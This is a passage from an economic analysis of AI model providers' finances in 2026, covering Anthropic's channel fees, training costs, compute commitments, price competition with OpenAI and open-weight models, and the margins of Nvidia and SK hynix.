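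Sales through Amazon's and Google's platforms grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025, when the fees were about 16 percent of those sales. In the first half of 2026, the increase in channel fees alone equalled 17 percent of all revenue. Cloud marketplaces still brought in nearly half of sales, so if the whole increase came from them, Anthropic paid about a third of what those customers spent. The rate that Amazon and Google charge has not necessarily doubled, because Anthropic's "channel partners" may well include other resellers. But an analyst who applied the 2025 rate to 2026 sales would have missed more than half of the cost.

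### Whether each model pays for its own training

American accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research costs as they incur them, rather than spread them over several years as they do with the cost of chips. If a provider spends $6 billion training a model that it then sells for two years, the whole $6 billion usually counts against profit before the first sale. Spreading the cost over those two years would make a growing provider look more profitable, but it would have the same amount of cash.

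Optimists use this point to defend providers that report losses. They argue that each model earns back more than its own training cost, and that the company loses money only because it is training a larger successor. In the following example, each model costs three times as much to train as the one before. After the cost of serving customers, each model earns twice its training cost, all in the year after it is trained.

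| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on training the next model | Cash for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion | −$5 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion | −$14 billion |
| 5 | $54 billion | nothing | +$54 billion | +$40 billion |

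A company can earn twice what it spent training each model and still lose more money every year until it stops training new ones. If each model earns *m* times its training cost, and the next model costs *g* times as much as the last, the company's cash for the year is (*m* − *g*) times what it spent on training the year before. When *m* is 2 and *g* is 3, the company loses money, and it would lose more if training costs grew faster. If *g* fell to 1.5, the company would make money every year while still training bigger models.

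Sceptics can object that in year 5 a provider collects the $54 billion without training a successor only if customers keep buying the old model. Most traffic on Vercel's gateway runs on models less than two months old, so a provider that stopped training would save $81 billion that year but could lose much of its revenue soon afterwards. If competition forces it to keep training, then training is in effect a recurring cost, and profit before training is a poor guide to what owners will receive. Most of the risk is also in the latest model. If the fourth model earned $13.5 billion instead of $54 billion, the company would lose half a billion dollars over the five years, even though the other three had earned twice what they cost to train.

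Anthropic's figures for early 2026 are better than optimists need for their argument. It took in $3.93 billion from operations after paying for both serving customers and the period's training, so sales of current models more than covered work on the next ones. Tully reports that in the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic collected less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it was collecting $2.08.

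It is less clear that this was stable. Damodaran lists a shortage of computing capacity among the factors that slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. A provider that cannot get all the chips it wants will also spend less on training than it planned, which makes its cash flow look healthier than it would if the provider had spent the full amount. In the third quarter, with more capacity, revenue per dollar of compute fell back to $1.72.

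### Computing bills that stay fixed when sales fall

A non-cancellable commitment is a contract to pay for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because reporters worked from different versions of the prospectus. The $518 billion figure, reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), comes from the draft that leaked in September. The October filing left the total blank, and Tully reached $630 billion by adding up seven contracts. On November 2, Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

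Some of this money is committed much more firmly than the rest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, sets out the terms of these contracts and those with SpaceXAI.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
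| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Minimum applies regardless of use; Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic can leave the first three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks the agreement and does not fix the problem. Tully estimates that 70 percent of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. That percentage does not apply to the $900.9 billion, which is a later and wider count of purchases and leases. The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the latest total, so the non-cancellable part is at least that large. The total may also omit an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for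 capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic excluded from its table of commitments in the October filing because the amount depends on what suppliers deliver.

Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing just to cover the computing it has already ordered. It owes $70.7 billion for that computing in the 12 months after September 2026. It expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year for the remaining 39 months. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $68 billion of revenue.

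If revenue over those 12 months came to $122 billion, the $70.7 billion would take 58 percent of it, the same share as compute took in the third quarter. At $90 billion of revenue, it would take 79 percent. At $70 billion, nothing would be left for staff, marketplace fees or any extra computing. (The effect on reported profit would be a little gentler, because some of the money may buy equipment whose cost the accounts spread over several years.)

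Ordering too little compute is also expensive. About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter was for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Compute rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue between the second and third quarters. The short-term premium would explain the whole increase if the same capacity cost about a third less under long contracts, which is plausible. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as dedicated data centres open. In return for the lower price, Anthropic would have to keep paying even if it no longer needed the capacity.

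Anthropic's customers have promised it far less money than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Companies report customers' commitments as remaining performance obligations, the sum of what customers have already paid for future service and what they still owe under contracts they can't cancel. Anthropic's were $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than one quarter's revenue and about a fifth of what it owed suppliers over the following year.

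Anthropic's customers have mostly increased their spending so far, and those who were already buying a year earlier had raised it roughly ninefold by September 2026. Anthropic also depends less on a few buyers than it did in 2025, when two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of revenue. No single customer exceeded 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue over those nine months and 21 percent in the third quarter. Nearly three-quarters of revenue over the latest 12 months came from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000. This broad customer base protects Anthropic if one large buyer leaves, but it helps much less if many businesses cut their AI budgets at the same time.

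Anthropic could survive a bad year. At the end of September, before any proceeds from the share sale, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion in available credit. It could pay the first year's commitments from its cash and investments even if it sold nothing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. At the end of that month, its non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing were $54.6 billion. The larger commitments it has signed since then could also fit a low-growth scenario if its forecast for that scenario has risen along with sales, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the forecast.

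A longer shortfall would be harder to finance, because some of Anthropic's funding depends on its success. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer the part tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will provide another $15 billion in stages as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Other arrangements pass risk to suppliers. Four financial firms are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. This guarantee makes it easier for Anthropic to borrow, but leaves Broadcom's shareholders with part of the losses if demand is weaker than expected.

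### OpenAI's larger losses

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Most of its $60.4 billion net loss came from items not counted in the operating loss, as at Anthropic. Anthropic's operating loss that year was much smaller, at just over $8 billion, but similar relative to revenue, at about $1.75 for each dollar.

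By spring 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating margins had diverged. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a press report that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 with an operating margin of around −122 percent, which implies an operating loss of almost $7 billion. Anthropic's operating margin was −35 percent in the same quarter and +8 percent in the next. OpenAI's figures are unaudited, and the two companies may define the margin differently.

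OpenAI records only its own cut of Azure sales, which also makes its margin look worse, because any loss is a larger share of recorded revenue than of what customers spend. The two businesses differ too. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and serving those who pay nothing still takes computing power. OpenAI can earn revenue from some of them through advertisements, which it has begun to test, or subscriptions.

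A single quarter is a weak basis for projecting a model provider's profits far ahead. According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue rose 144 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026 while its compute bill rose only about 64 percent, turning an operating loss of $1.7 billion into a profit of nearly $1 billion. OpenAI could improve as quickly if its sales grew that much faster than its computing costs.

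OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in between 2026 and 2030, or about $56 billion a year. It would have to raise that money from investors or lenders. If it sold new shares for the whole amount at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the existing owners would keep about three-quarters of the company.

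## Judging whether price competition will erode model providers' margins

OpenAI and Anthropic need customers to keep paying much more for their models' answers than the answers cost to produce. A rival offering the same service limits what a provider can charge, as in the contract-checking example, and so does a cheaper but weaker model.

### How the next-best model caps the price

Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, gives an answer worth $100 to a buyer. An open-weight model answers the same question for $2, but its answer is less thorough and worth only $90. A buyer who chooses the open-weight model comes out $88 ahead. The frontier model has to leave the buyer at least as well off, so its price cannot exceed $12. In general:

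- highest price = quality gap + rival's price

The quality gap is the difference between what the two answers are worth to the buyer. The value of the task itself does not affect the ceiling, which would still be $12 if the answers were worth $10,000 and $9,990. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the gap when the open-weight price stays at $2 and the frontier provider spends $5 serving each answer.

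| Worth of open-weight answer | Quality gap | Highest frontier price | Gross margin at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $32 | 84% |
| $90 | $10 | $12 | 58% |
| $95 | $5 | $7 | 29% |
| $97 | $3 | $5 | 0% |
| $100 | $0 | $2 | loses $3 per answer |

Once open-weight models are cheap, further cuts in their price lower the ceiling only slightly. Halving the $2 price lowers it by $1, while halving the $10 gap lowers it by $5.

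For many tasks, the gap depends on how much a mistake costs. If the frontier model gets 2 answers in 100 wrong and the open-weight model gets 5 wrong, the frontier model prevents 3 mistakes per 100 answers. When a mistake costs $10 to fix, the gap is worth 30 cents an answer, and the ceiling of $2.30 is below the cost of serving. When a mistake costs $10,000, the gap is worth $300 an answer and the ceiling is $302. The frontier provider can therefore earn a high margin on some kinds of work and none on others, even against the same competitor.

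The most a provider can charge depends on the buyer's best alternative, which may be another frontier model. If a second provider sold an answer worth $99 for $7, the first could charge no more than $8, even though it could charge $12 if the open-weight model were the only alternative.

### What pushes prices down to cost

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how undercutting can push prices down to cost. Suppose two providers have identical models, and each can serve every customer at a cost of $5 an answer. If one charges $12, the other can charge $11.90 and take the whole market. The first then has a reason to charge $11.80, and both have a reason to keep undercutting until the price reaches $5. At that price, even with only two sellers, neither earns a margin or recovers what it spent on training.

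Antoine Augustin Cournot had reached a milder result in 1838 by assuming that sellers choose how much to produce and the price then settles where buyers take all of it. Each seller holds back some output because selling more would lower the price of everything it sells. Suppose nobody would pay $65 for an answer, each dollar off that price adds the same number of sales, and serving an answer costs $5. With *n* identical sellers, the price is (65 + 5*n*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

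| Number of sellers | Price | Margin over serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | $30 |
| 2 | $25 | $20 |
| 3 | $20 | $15 |
| 5 | $15 | $10 |
| 11 | $10 | $5 |

In 1983, the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that if companies build capacity first and then compete on price, the result can be Cournot's price, because a seller with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting. Model providers resemble that case because they reserve computing capacity years ahead. Their products also differ, so a price cut attracts only some of a rival's customers, which keeps prices above cost even when capacity is plentiful.

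The companies that host open-weight models come closest to meeting Bertrand's assumptions, since several of them sell the same model and none had to pay to train it. But Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells only 11 or 12 percent more, rather than taking the whole market.

High fixed costs make a price war especially destructive. Suppose a provider has spent $6 billion on training and sells a billion answers a year at a serving cost of $5 each. It must charge $11 an answer to break even in one year. If a price war pushes the price to $7, it earns $2 billion after serving costs, which leaves it $4 billion short. It would lose the full $6 billion if it left the market, so it keeps selling, and its rivals reason the same way. Long-term computing contracts can push prices even lower, because a provider that must pay for idle chips may accept less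 than $5.

The same fixed costs discourage new rivals. At a price of $15, the provider makes $4 billion. A newcomer would have to spend $6 billion on a model, and it would stay out if it expected its entry to lower the price to $7. High margins can then last for years without attracting entrants.

This deterrent is weaker against companies that already own the chips or have other reasons to enter. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3 percent of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian cites SpaceXAI's large computing capacity and expects the company to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. In the Cournot example, adding a third seller reduces the margin on each answer by a quarter.

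### When a provider's customers compete with each other

Model providers also sell to software companies that compete among themselves, and cheaper applications can affect the provider in two opposite ways. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model one provider and two firms that build rival products on its model, as Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with legal assistants. Each firm pays the provider for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the firm's own data, and pays again whenever a customer uses the product. Demand for firm *i*, whose rival is firm *j*, is:

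d_i = 1 − p_i − θ_p(p_i − p_j) + q_i + θ_q(q_i − q_j)

Here *p* is a product's price and *q* is its quality, which rises with fine-tuning. Customers' readiness to switch products is measured by θ_p for a lower price and θ_q for better quality. The provider sets its fees first. The firms then decide how much fine-tuning to buy, and finally set their own prices.

When θ_p rises, the firms cut their prices, people use the products more, and the provider collects more usage fees. But the firms earn less per sale, so they have less reason to pay for fine-tuning. The provider loses fine-tuning revenue, and the poorer products attract less use. Qian and colleagues find that the provider's profit falls if θ_q is above a threshold and rises if it is below. When customers care strongly about relative quality, the provider charges more for fine-tuning, so it loses more when firms cut back. Stronger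 competition on quality always raises the provider's profit.

The model leaves out the provider's own rivals, which matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI. It also counts the provider's computing costs only for fine-tuning, as if extra usage were free to serve. This makes price competition among customers look better for the provider than it would be in practice.

Real software firms can also move their spending to another model provider, and they have a reason to do so when their current one starts competing with them. Sacra cites a press report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

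### The commoditisation case

A product becomes a commodity when buyers treat sellers' versions as interchangeable and choose on price. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this has already happened to large AI models. Developers train mostly on public internet text, which any well-funded team can collect, and the main techniques for training cheaply are in published papers. By Grogan's figures, GPT-4 cost an estimated $60 million to $100 million to train and GPT-4.5 about $500 million. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, with reasoning comparable to OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost below $6 million. Part of the saving came from using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time.

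Those costs are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek's figure covers only the computing for a final training run and excludes earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. R1 also matched a level that OpenAI had already reached, so it is good evidence that imitation is cheap but weaker evidence that a company can reach the frontier first on a small budget. Grogan declared the era over in March 2026, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $19 billion. Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October.

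Commoditisation could still reduce margins even if open-weight models never catch up, because they only have to come close on the work that customers pay for. PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. If the $10 gap in the first example halved every nine months, the ceiling would drop from $12 to $7 after nine months and to $4.50 after 18, below the $5 cost of serving. A provider could restore its margin by releasing a better model, but it would have to pay for the training.

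Customers on Vercel's gateway already send more than half their tokens to open-weight models, at about an eighth of the average price of proprietary models. Larger companies may hesitate to send their data to a Chinese developer, but they can use its models through an American host. Sacra reports that one such host, Fireworks, runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and retains no customer data. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model, which gives it more control over its costs and keeps customers in its own product.

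Many businesses also have accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating." He thought some open models were already as good.

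Prices kept falling in the autumn. According to Kharazian, the average price per million tokens on Ramp fell 21 percent in the month to early November, while October token spending rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39 percent between October and November, while spending rose 8 percent. For October, EconoTimes reports a 40 percent rise in spending, while Ramp reports a rise of less than 2 percent in total AI spending. This disagreement makes the two sources a poor guide to how fast the market is growing, but both show usage growing faster than spending.

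### Why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144 percent in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). About 85 of the 97 percentage points of that fall are due to the larger base from which third-quarter growth was measured. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter, and if it had added the same amount in the third, growth would still have dropped to 59 percent.

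Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, $1.4 billion less than in the second. The company says lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts cost it about $600 million. If price cuts cost it little in the second quarter, they account for about two-fifths of the shortfall, and the rest is a real slowdown. Without the $600 million loss, revenue would have grown by 52 percent.

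SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) also gives price cuts more weight than summer holidays in explaining Anthropic's revenue shortfall. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so a customer with a fixed amount of work could have cut its bill by up to 40 percent. The December holidays reduce usage by about 20 percent for two weeks, which lowers the quarter's total by about 3 percent, but Anthropic's shortfall was about 8 percent of the quarter's revenue.

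A few heavy users provide most of the revenue, so changes in their spending matter most. In Ramp's later figures, median monthly spending per employee among the top 1 percent of AI spenders fell from $9,873 in July to $9,568 in September, then rose to about $10,200 by October. One such firm spends as much as about 600 typical firms of the same size, so new customers could not quickly make up for cuts by these heavy users.

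Damodaran offers three explanations for the remaining $800 million or so: OpenAI's gains, limited computing capacity and some businesses' move to cheaper open models. Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Financial Times, adds that Meta and Microsoft, both important Anthropic customers, were using more of their own AI tools, and that Anthropic had deliberately restricted revenue linked to the copying of its models by distillation.

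OpenAI released a stronger model in July, and by the end of September the company's run rate was close to $50 billion, about double the figure for March. Between July and September, the share of Ramp's customers that paid OpenAI rose from 39.7 to 40.6 percent and the share that paid Anthropic rose from 43.5 to 43.8 percent, so businesses were not abandoning Anthropic in large numbers. However, these shares would not reflect much of the switching, because a company that pays both can move most of its work to OpenAI and still count as a customer of each.

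The effect of cheaper models is harder to judge from market shares, because a rival can push down other companies' prices without selling anything. If a customer threatens to move to an open-weight model and Anthropic responds with a discount, the open-weight model's share stays the same and the lost revenue is counted among Anthropic's price cuts. The $600 million may therefore be due partly to open-weight models and partly to OpenAI.

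Anthropic's decision to spend about $5 billion in the quarter on expensive short-term capacity is consistent with a shortage of computing. The price cuts are harder to reconcile with a shortage, since a company that cannot serve more customers usually has no reason to lower its prices. Anthropic could still have cut them if the new models needed less computing for each task, or if it was willing to give up revenue to stop customers leaving for good. Forkast, a news site, gives the second explanation for Anthropic's lower prices for cached text, which is text a model has already processed and can reuse.

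CFi.CN's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026) summarises a broker's report that Anthropic cut the price of cached text by 60 percent and its list prices by 20 percent in September. Its share on OpenRouter then rose from 13.3 to 34.8 percent, and delays suggested that its computing capacity was nearly full. If this is right, demand was strong, but many of the new customers came for the lower price and might leave if a rival charged less. The summary also claims that the cuts reduced annual revenue by nearly $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. Anthropic's own $600 million would cover less than six days of that loss, so the claim is hard to believe unless the cuts came at the very end of the quarter.

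Evidence from later months could help separate the causes. If computing capacity was the main limit, Anthropic's revenue should grow faster as new capacity opens, without further price cuts. If rivals were the main limit, Anthropic will have to keep cutting prices. The October data are inconclusive. Sacra estimates an $80 billion run rate, up from $65 billion in July, which implies growth of about 7 percent a month, but token spending with Anthropic on Ramp hardly rose.

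### The case for lasting margins

Buyers have continued to spend most of their money on the best models. Kharazian finds that Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra received 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent a month earlier. At Anthropic's list prices, as reported by Sacra, an agent task that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000 would cost 24 cents with Sonnet 5.5, 48 cents with Opus 5.5 and $1.20 with Fable 5.1. A customer who chooses Fable over Sonnet must expect the better result to be worth at least 96 cents more per attempt.

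This advantage may not extend to new kinds of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and software mistakes can be expensive. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects such work to suit faster, cheaper models, so total spending could grow while customers become less willing, on average, to pay more for better models.

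Integration also offers protection from price competition, because a business that has built a model into its software has to test a replacement, rewrite instructions and perhaps seek new security approvals before it can switch. PitchBook argues that these obstacles last longer than a lead on benchmarks. By its figures, Claude Code had 54 percent of the business coding market, and customers had built it into the systems that test and release their software and check that it complies with regulations. PitchBook also warns that this leaves Anthropic heavily dependent on coding.

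A switching cost raises the price ceiling less for customers that buy more. If moving costs $1 million, a customer that expects to buy 100,000 answers will stay unless the rival is more than $10 cheaper per answer. A customer that expects to buy 20 million will move to save 6 cents per answer. Large customers often have more software to change, so their switching costs are probably higher too, but those costs would have to be 200 times higher to let the provider charge the same premium per answer.

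Damodaran points out that nobody has fully tested whether Anthropic's customers will stay, and that businesses may cut spending on AI agents in a downturn. Existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year, but AI budgets were growing during that time and Claude was among the best models for coding. A better test would be whether customers stay when a rival is equally good and clearly cheaper.

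Scarce computing can support prices in the way Cournot described, because a provider with no spare chips cannot serve a rival's customers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, is more pessimistic about the shortage. Chip rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and Phillips describes the industry's costs as increasingly "underwater" relative to what customers pay.

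The comparison leaves out how many tokens a chip can produce. If the rent on a chip rises by 20 percent but better software doubles its output, the cost of each token falls by 40 percent. Anthropic's revenue was still well above its computing bill in the third quarter. Phillips is right, though, that the shortage costs providers money, because they have to pay the higher rents. The shortage should ease as new data centres open. Peterson says the challenge will then be to fill the reserved capacity at prices that cover its cost. Providers with empty data centres would have a strong reason to cut prices.

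Optimists also point to how quickly Anthropic's margins improved in the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects Anthropic to reinvest those margins in models that extend its lead, and thinks it could become the first company worth $6 trillion. But margins can improve even if pricing power does not. If a provider's price falls from $10 to $8 while its serving cost falls from $5 to $3, its gross margin rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. Once rivals achieve the same saving, competition can push the price down further. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin had already fallen from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, mainly because of its spending on short-term computing.

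The most ambitious version of the optimistic argument is that AI will speed up AI research, so the company with the best model will build the next one sooner. Suppose rivals need nine months to match each new model. If research doubled in speed and they still needed nine months, they would be behind by what used to be 18 months of progress. The quality gap would widen, which would raise the price ceiling wherever customers valued the extra ability.

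Rivals can also use AI in their research, and can train on the answers of a leader's models unless the leader prevents it. The lead has also changed hands so far. Sacra describes work moving between OpenAI and Anthropic with each release, the opposite of what a compounding lead would produce. If a lead does start to compound, open-weight models should take longer and longer to match each new frontier model. Peterson mentions self-improving AI as something investors may have had in mind, but could not establish how much it affected the prices they paid.

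### Assets that protect incumbents

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's argument to AI. They predicted that control of scarce complementary assets would probably concentrate the industry, as it had in earlier technological upheavals, and leave newcomers in subordinate roles. They thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete against other giants.

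Two years later, the prediction looks partly right. Anthropic, a newcomer, hardly looks subordinate, since it took 60.5 percent of token spending on Ramp in one week of October. But it still depends on Google and Amazon, which sell competing models, for computing and a large share of its sales. Open-weight models have not depended on a tech giant breaking with its peers, since the leading challengers offering them include smaller Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

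Anthropic is also trying to make its knowledge harder to copy. Forkast reports that new customers using its API can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, a restriction meant to hinder distillation. If such measures fail and models become more alike, high entry costs could keep the number of large companies small, but by Teece's argument, model providers' margins could still shrink.

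## Testing the profits of chip makers and cloud companies

Teece argues that when products become alike, profit moves to whoever controls a scarce asset that every seller needs. In 2026 the scarcest assets in AI are advanced chips and the memory that goes with them. Nvidia's operating profit for the three months to late October was well over twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI for a similar period. The value of that profit to shareholders depends on how much of it would remain if supply caught up with demand, or if the companies buying the chips ran short of money.

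### What Nvidia and SK hynix earn

Nvidia and SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, both reported record sales in the autumn. SK hynix makes high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. The SK hynix figures below come from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

| | Nvidia | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | to October 25, 2026 | July to September 2026 |
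| Revenue | $115.8 billion | 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) |
| Revenue growth over a year | 103% | 328% |
| Operating profit | $77.5 billion | 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) |
| Operating margin | 67% | 80% |
| Operating margin a year earlier | 63% | 47% |

The two companies reached these margins differently. Nvidia's cost of sales almost doubled over the year, roughly in line with its revenue, so most of its growth came from selling more equipment. SK hynix's operating costs rose by only about 63 percent while its revenue more than quadrupled. About 90 won of every extra 100 won of revenue became operating profit, so the company must have been charging far more for its memory.

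SK hynix's profit would therefore fall very quickly if memory prices fell. If it had sold the same memory at half the price, its operating profit would have been 31 trillion won instead of 83 trillion. At a quarter of the price, operating profit would have been about 5 trillion won, a margin of 19 percent, and revenue would still have been slightly higher than a year earlier.

### Why memory is so expensive

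New memory factories take years to build. Until they open, output can't rise much, so the price rises until some buyers drop out. Suppose the world's factories can make 100 units of memory at a cost of $20 each. AI companies want 50 units and would pay up to $200 each. Phone and computer makers want 80 units, but they would pay up to $90 each for 50 of them and only $30 each for the other 30. The price settles at $90. All 100 units sell at that price, including the 50 that AI companies would have paid $200 each for, and the memory makers earn a profit of $7,000.

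If new factories raise output to 130 units and demand stays the same, the makers have to cut the price to $30 to sell everything. The 30 percent increase in supply cuts their profit by 81 percent, to $1,300. But if AI companies want 80 units by the time the factories open, the price stays at $90 and profit rises to $9,100. Forecasting memory profits therefore requires forecasting whether AI demand or factory space will grow faster.

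Some buyers seem to be dropping out, as in the example. Nvidia says in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* that high prices for memory and whole systems held back its sales for consumer PCs.

SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. According to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, the company's reasons are that advanced manufacturing processes are getting harder and new plants take a long time to build. A seller has an interest in predicting a long shortage, since customers who believe it will sign contracts at high prices. SK hynix is also adding capacity. It plans to bring its M15X plant to full output by the end of the year, and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, reports that a first plant at Yongin will help push 2027 investment well above this year's level. Its main rivals, Samsung and Micron, have the same reason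 to build.

Long-term contracts would partly protect SK hynix if chip prices fell. It has signed them with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They usually last five years, and prices can move with the market only within an agreed range. The rest of its output has no such protection. The contracts also depend on customers still being able to pay if AI spending falls.

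High margins at one supplier can raise costs at another. Nvidia buys memory for its systems, and Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes the expected fall in Nvidia's gross margin to the sharp rise in memory prices. In August Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the quarter ending in January, down from 75 percent in July. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the January quarter, so each percentage point of margin is worth $1.3 billion. The company has been passing on part of its higher memory costs by raising its own prices by about 15 percent, according to an investor quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*.

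Nvidia has also protected its supplies by ordering years ahead. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, and then to $390 billion in October. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, which would take it to roughly $740 billion. At the gross margin it forecasts, $390 billion would cover nearly two years of costs at that level of sales. The orders make it harder for rivals to get parts, but they would become a burden if Nvidia's customers stopped buying.

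### When customers build their own chips

Large customers can try to avoid paying some of Nvidia's 75 percent gross margin by designing chips themselves. Google already does this, and Anthropic rents Google's chips. Frost and colleagues find that the big American technology companies worked in an average of two layers of the AI supply chain in the early 2000s and now work in three or four.

Nvidia estimates that one planned site in Ohio would hold about 1.5 million of its processors at a time and bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, or at least $100,000 per processor, including the surrounding equipment. If a hyperscaler spent $5 billion designing its own chips and could do the same work with them for $75,000 each, it would recover the design cost after 200,000 chips, less than a seventh of the number planned for Ohio. Only a few companies buy on that scale, but they are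 Nvidia's largest customers.

But the $75,000 has to include everything the buyer loses by leaving Nvidia. Kerravala argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain around the chip. Nvidia also releases new products every year, so a company that spends three years designing its own chip has to match a product that did not exist when it started. Kerravala says hyperscalers put Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor needed.

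While chips are scarce, a hyperscaler can use every chip it makes and still buy as many as Nvidia will sell it, so in-house chips take little revenue from Nvidia today. They would take more in a glut, because a company that has already paid to design and make its own chips would probably use those first and cut its outside orders.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

*Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers give a minimum for their part of that investment. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, lists $60.1 billion of these sales in the October quarter. Adding the two previous quarters gives about $152 billion in nine months, which excludes the hyperscalers' spending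 on buildings, power and other companies' chips.

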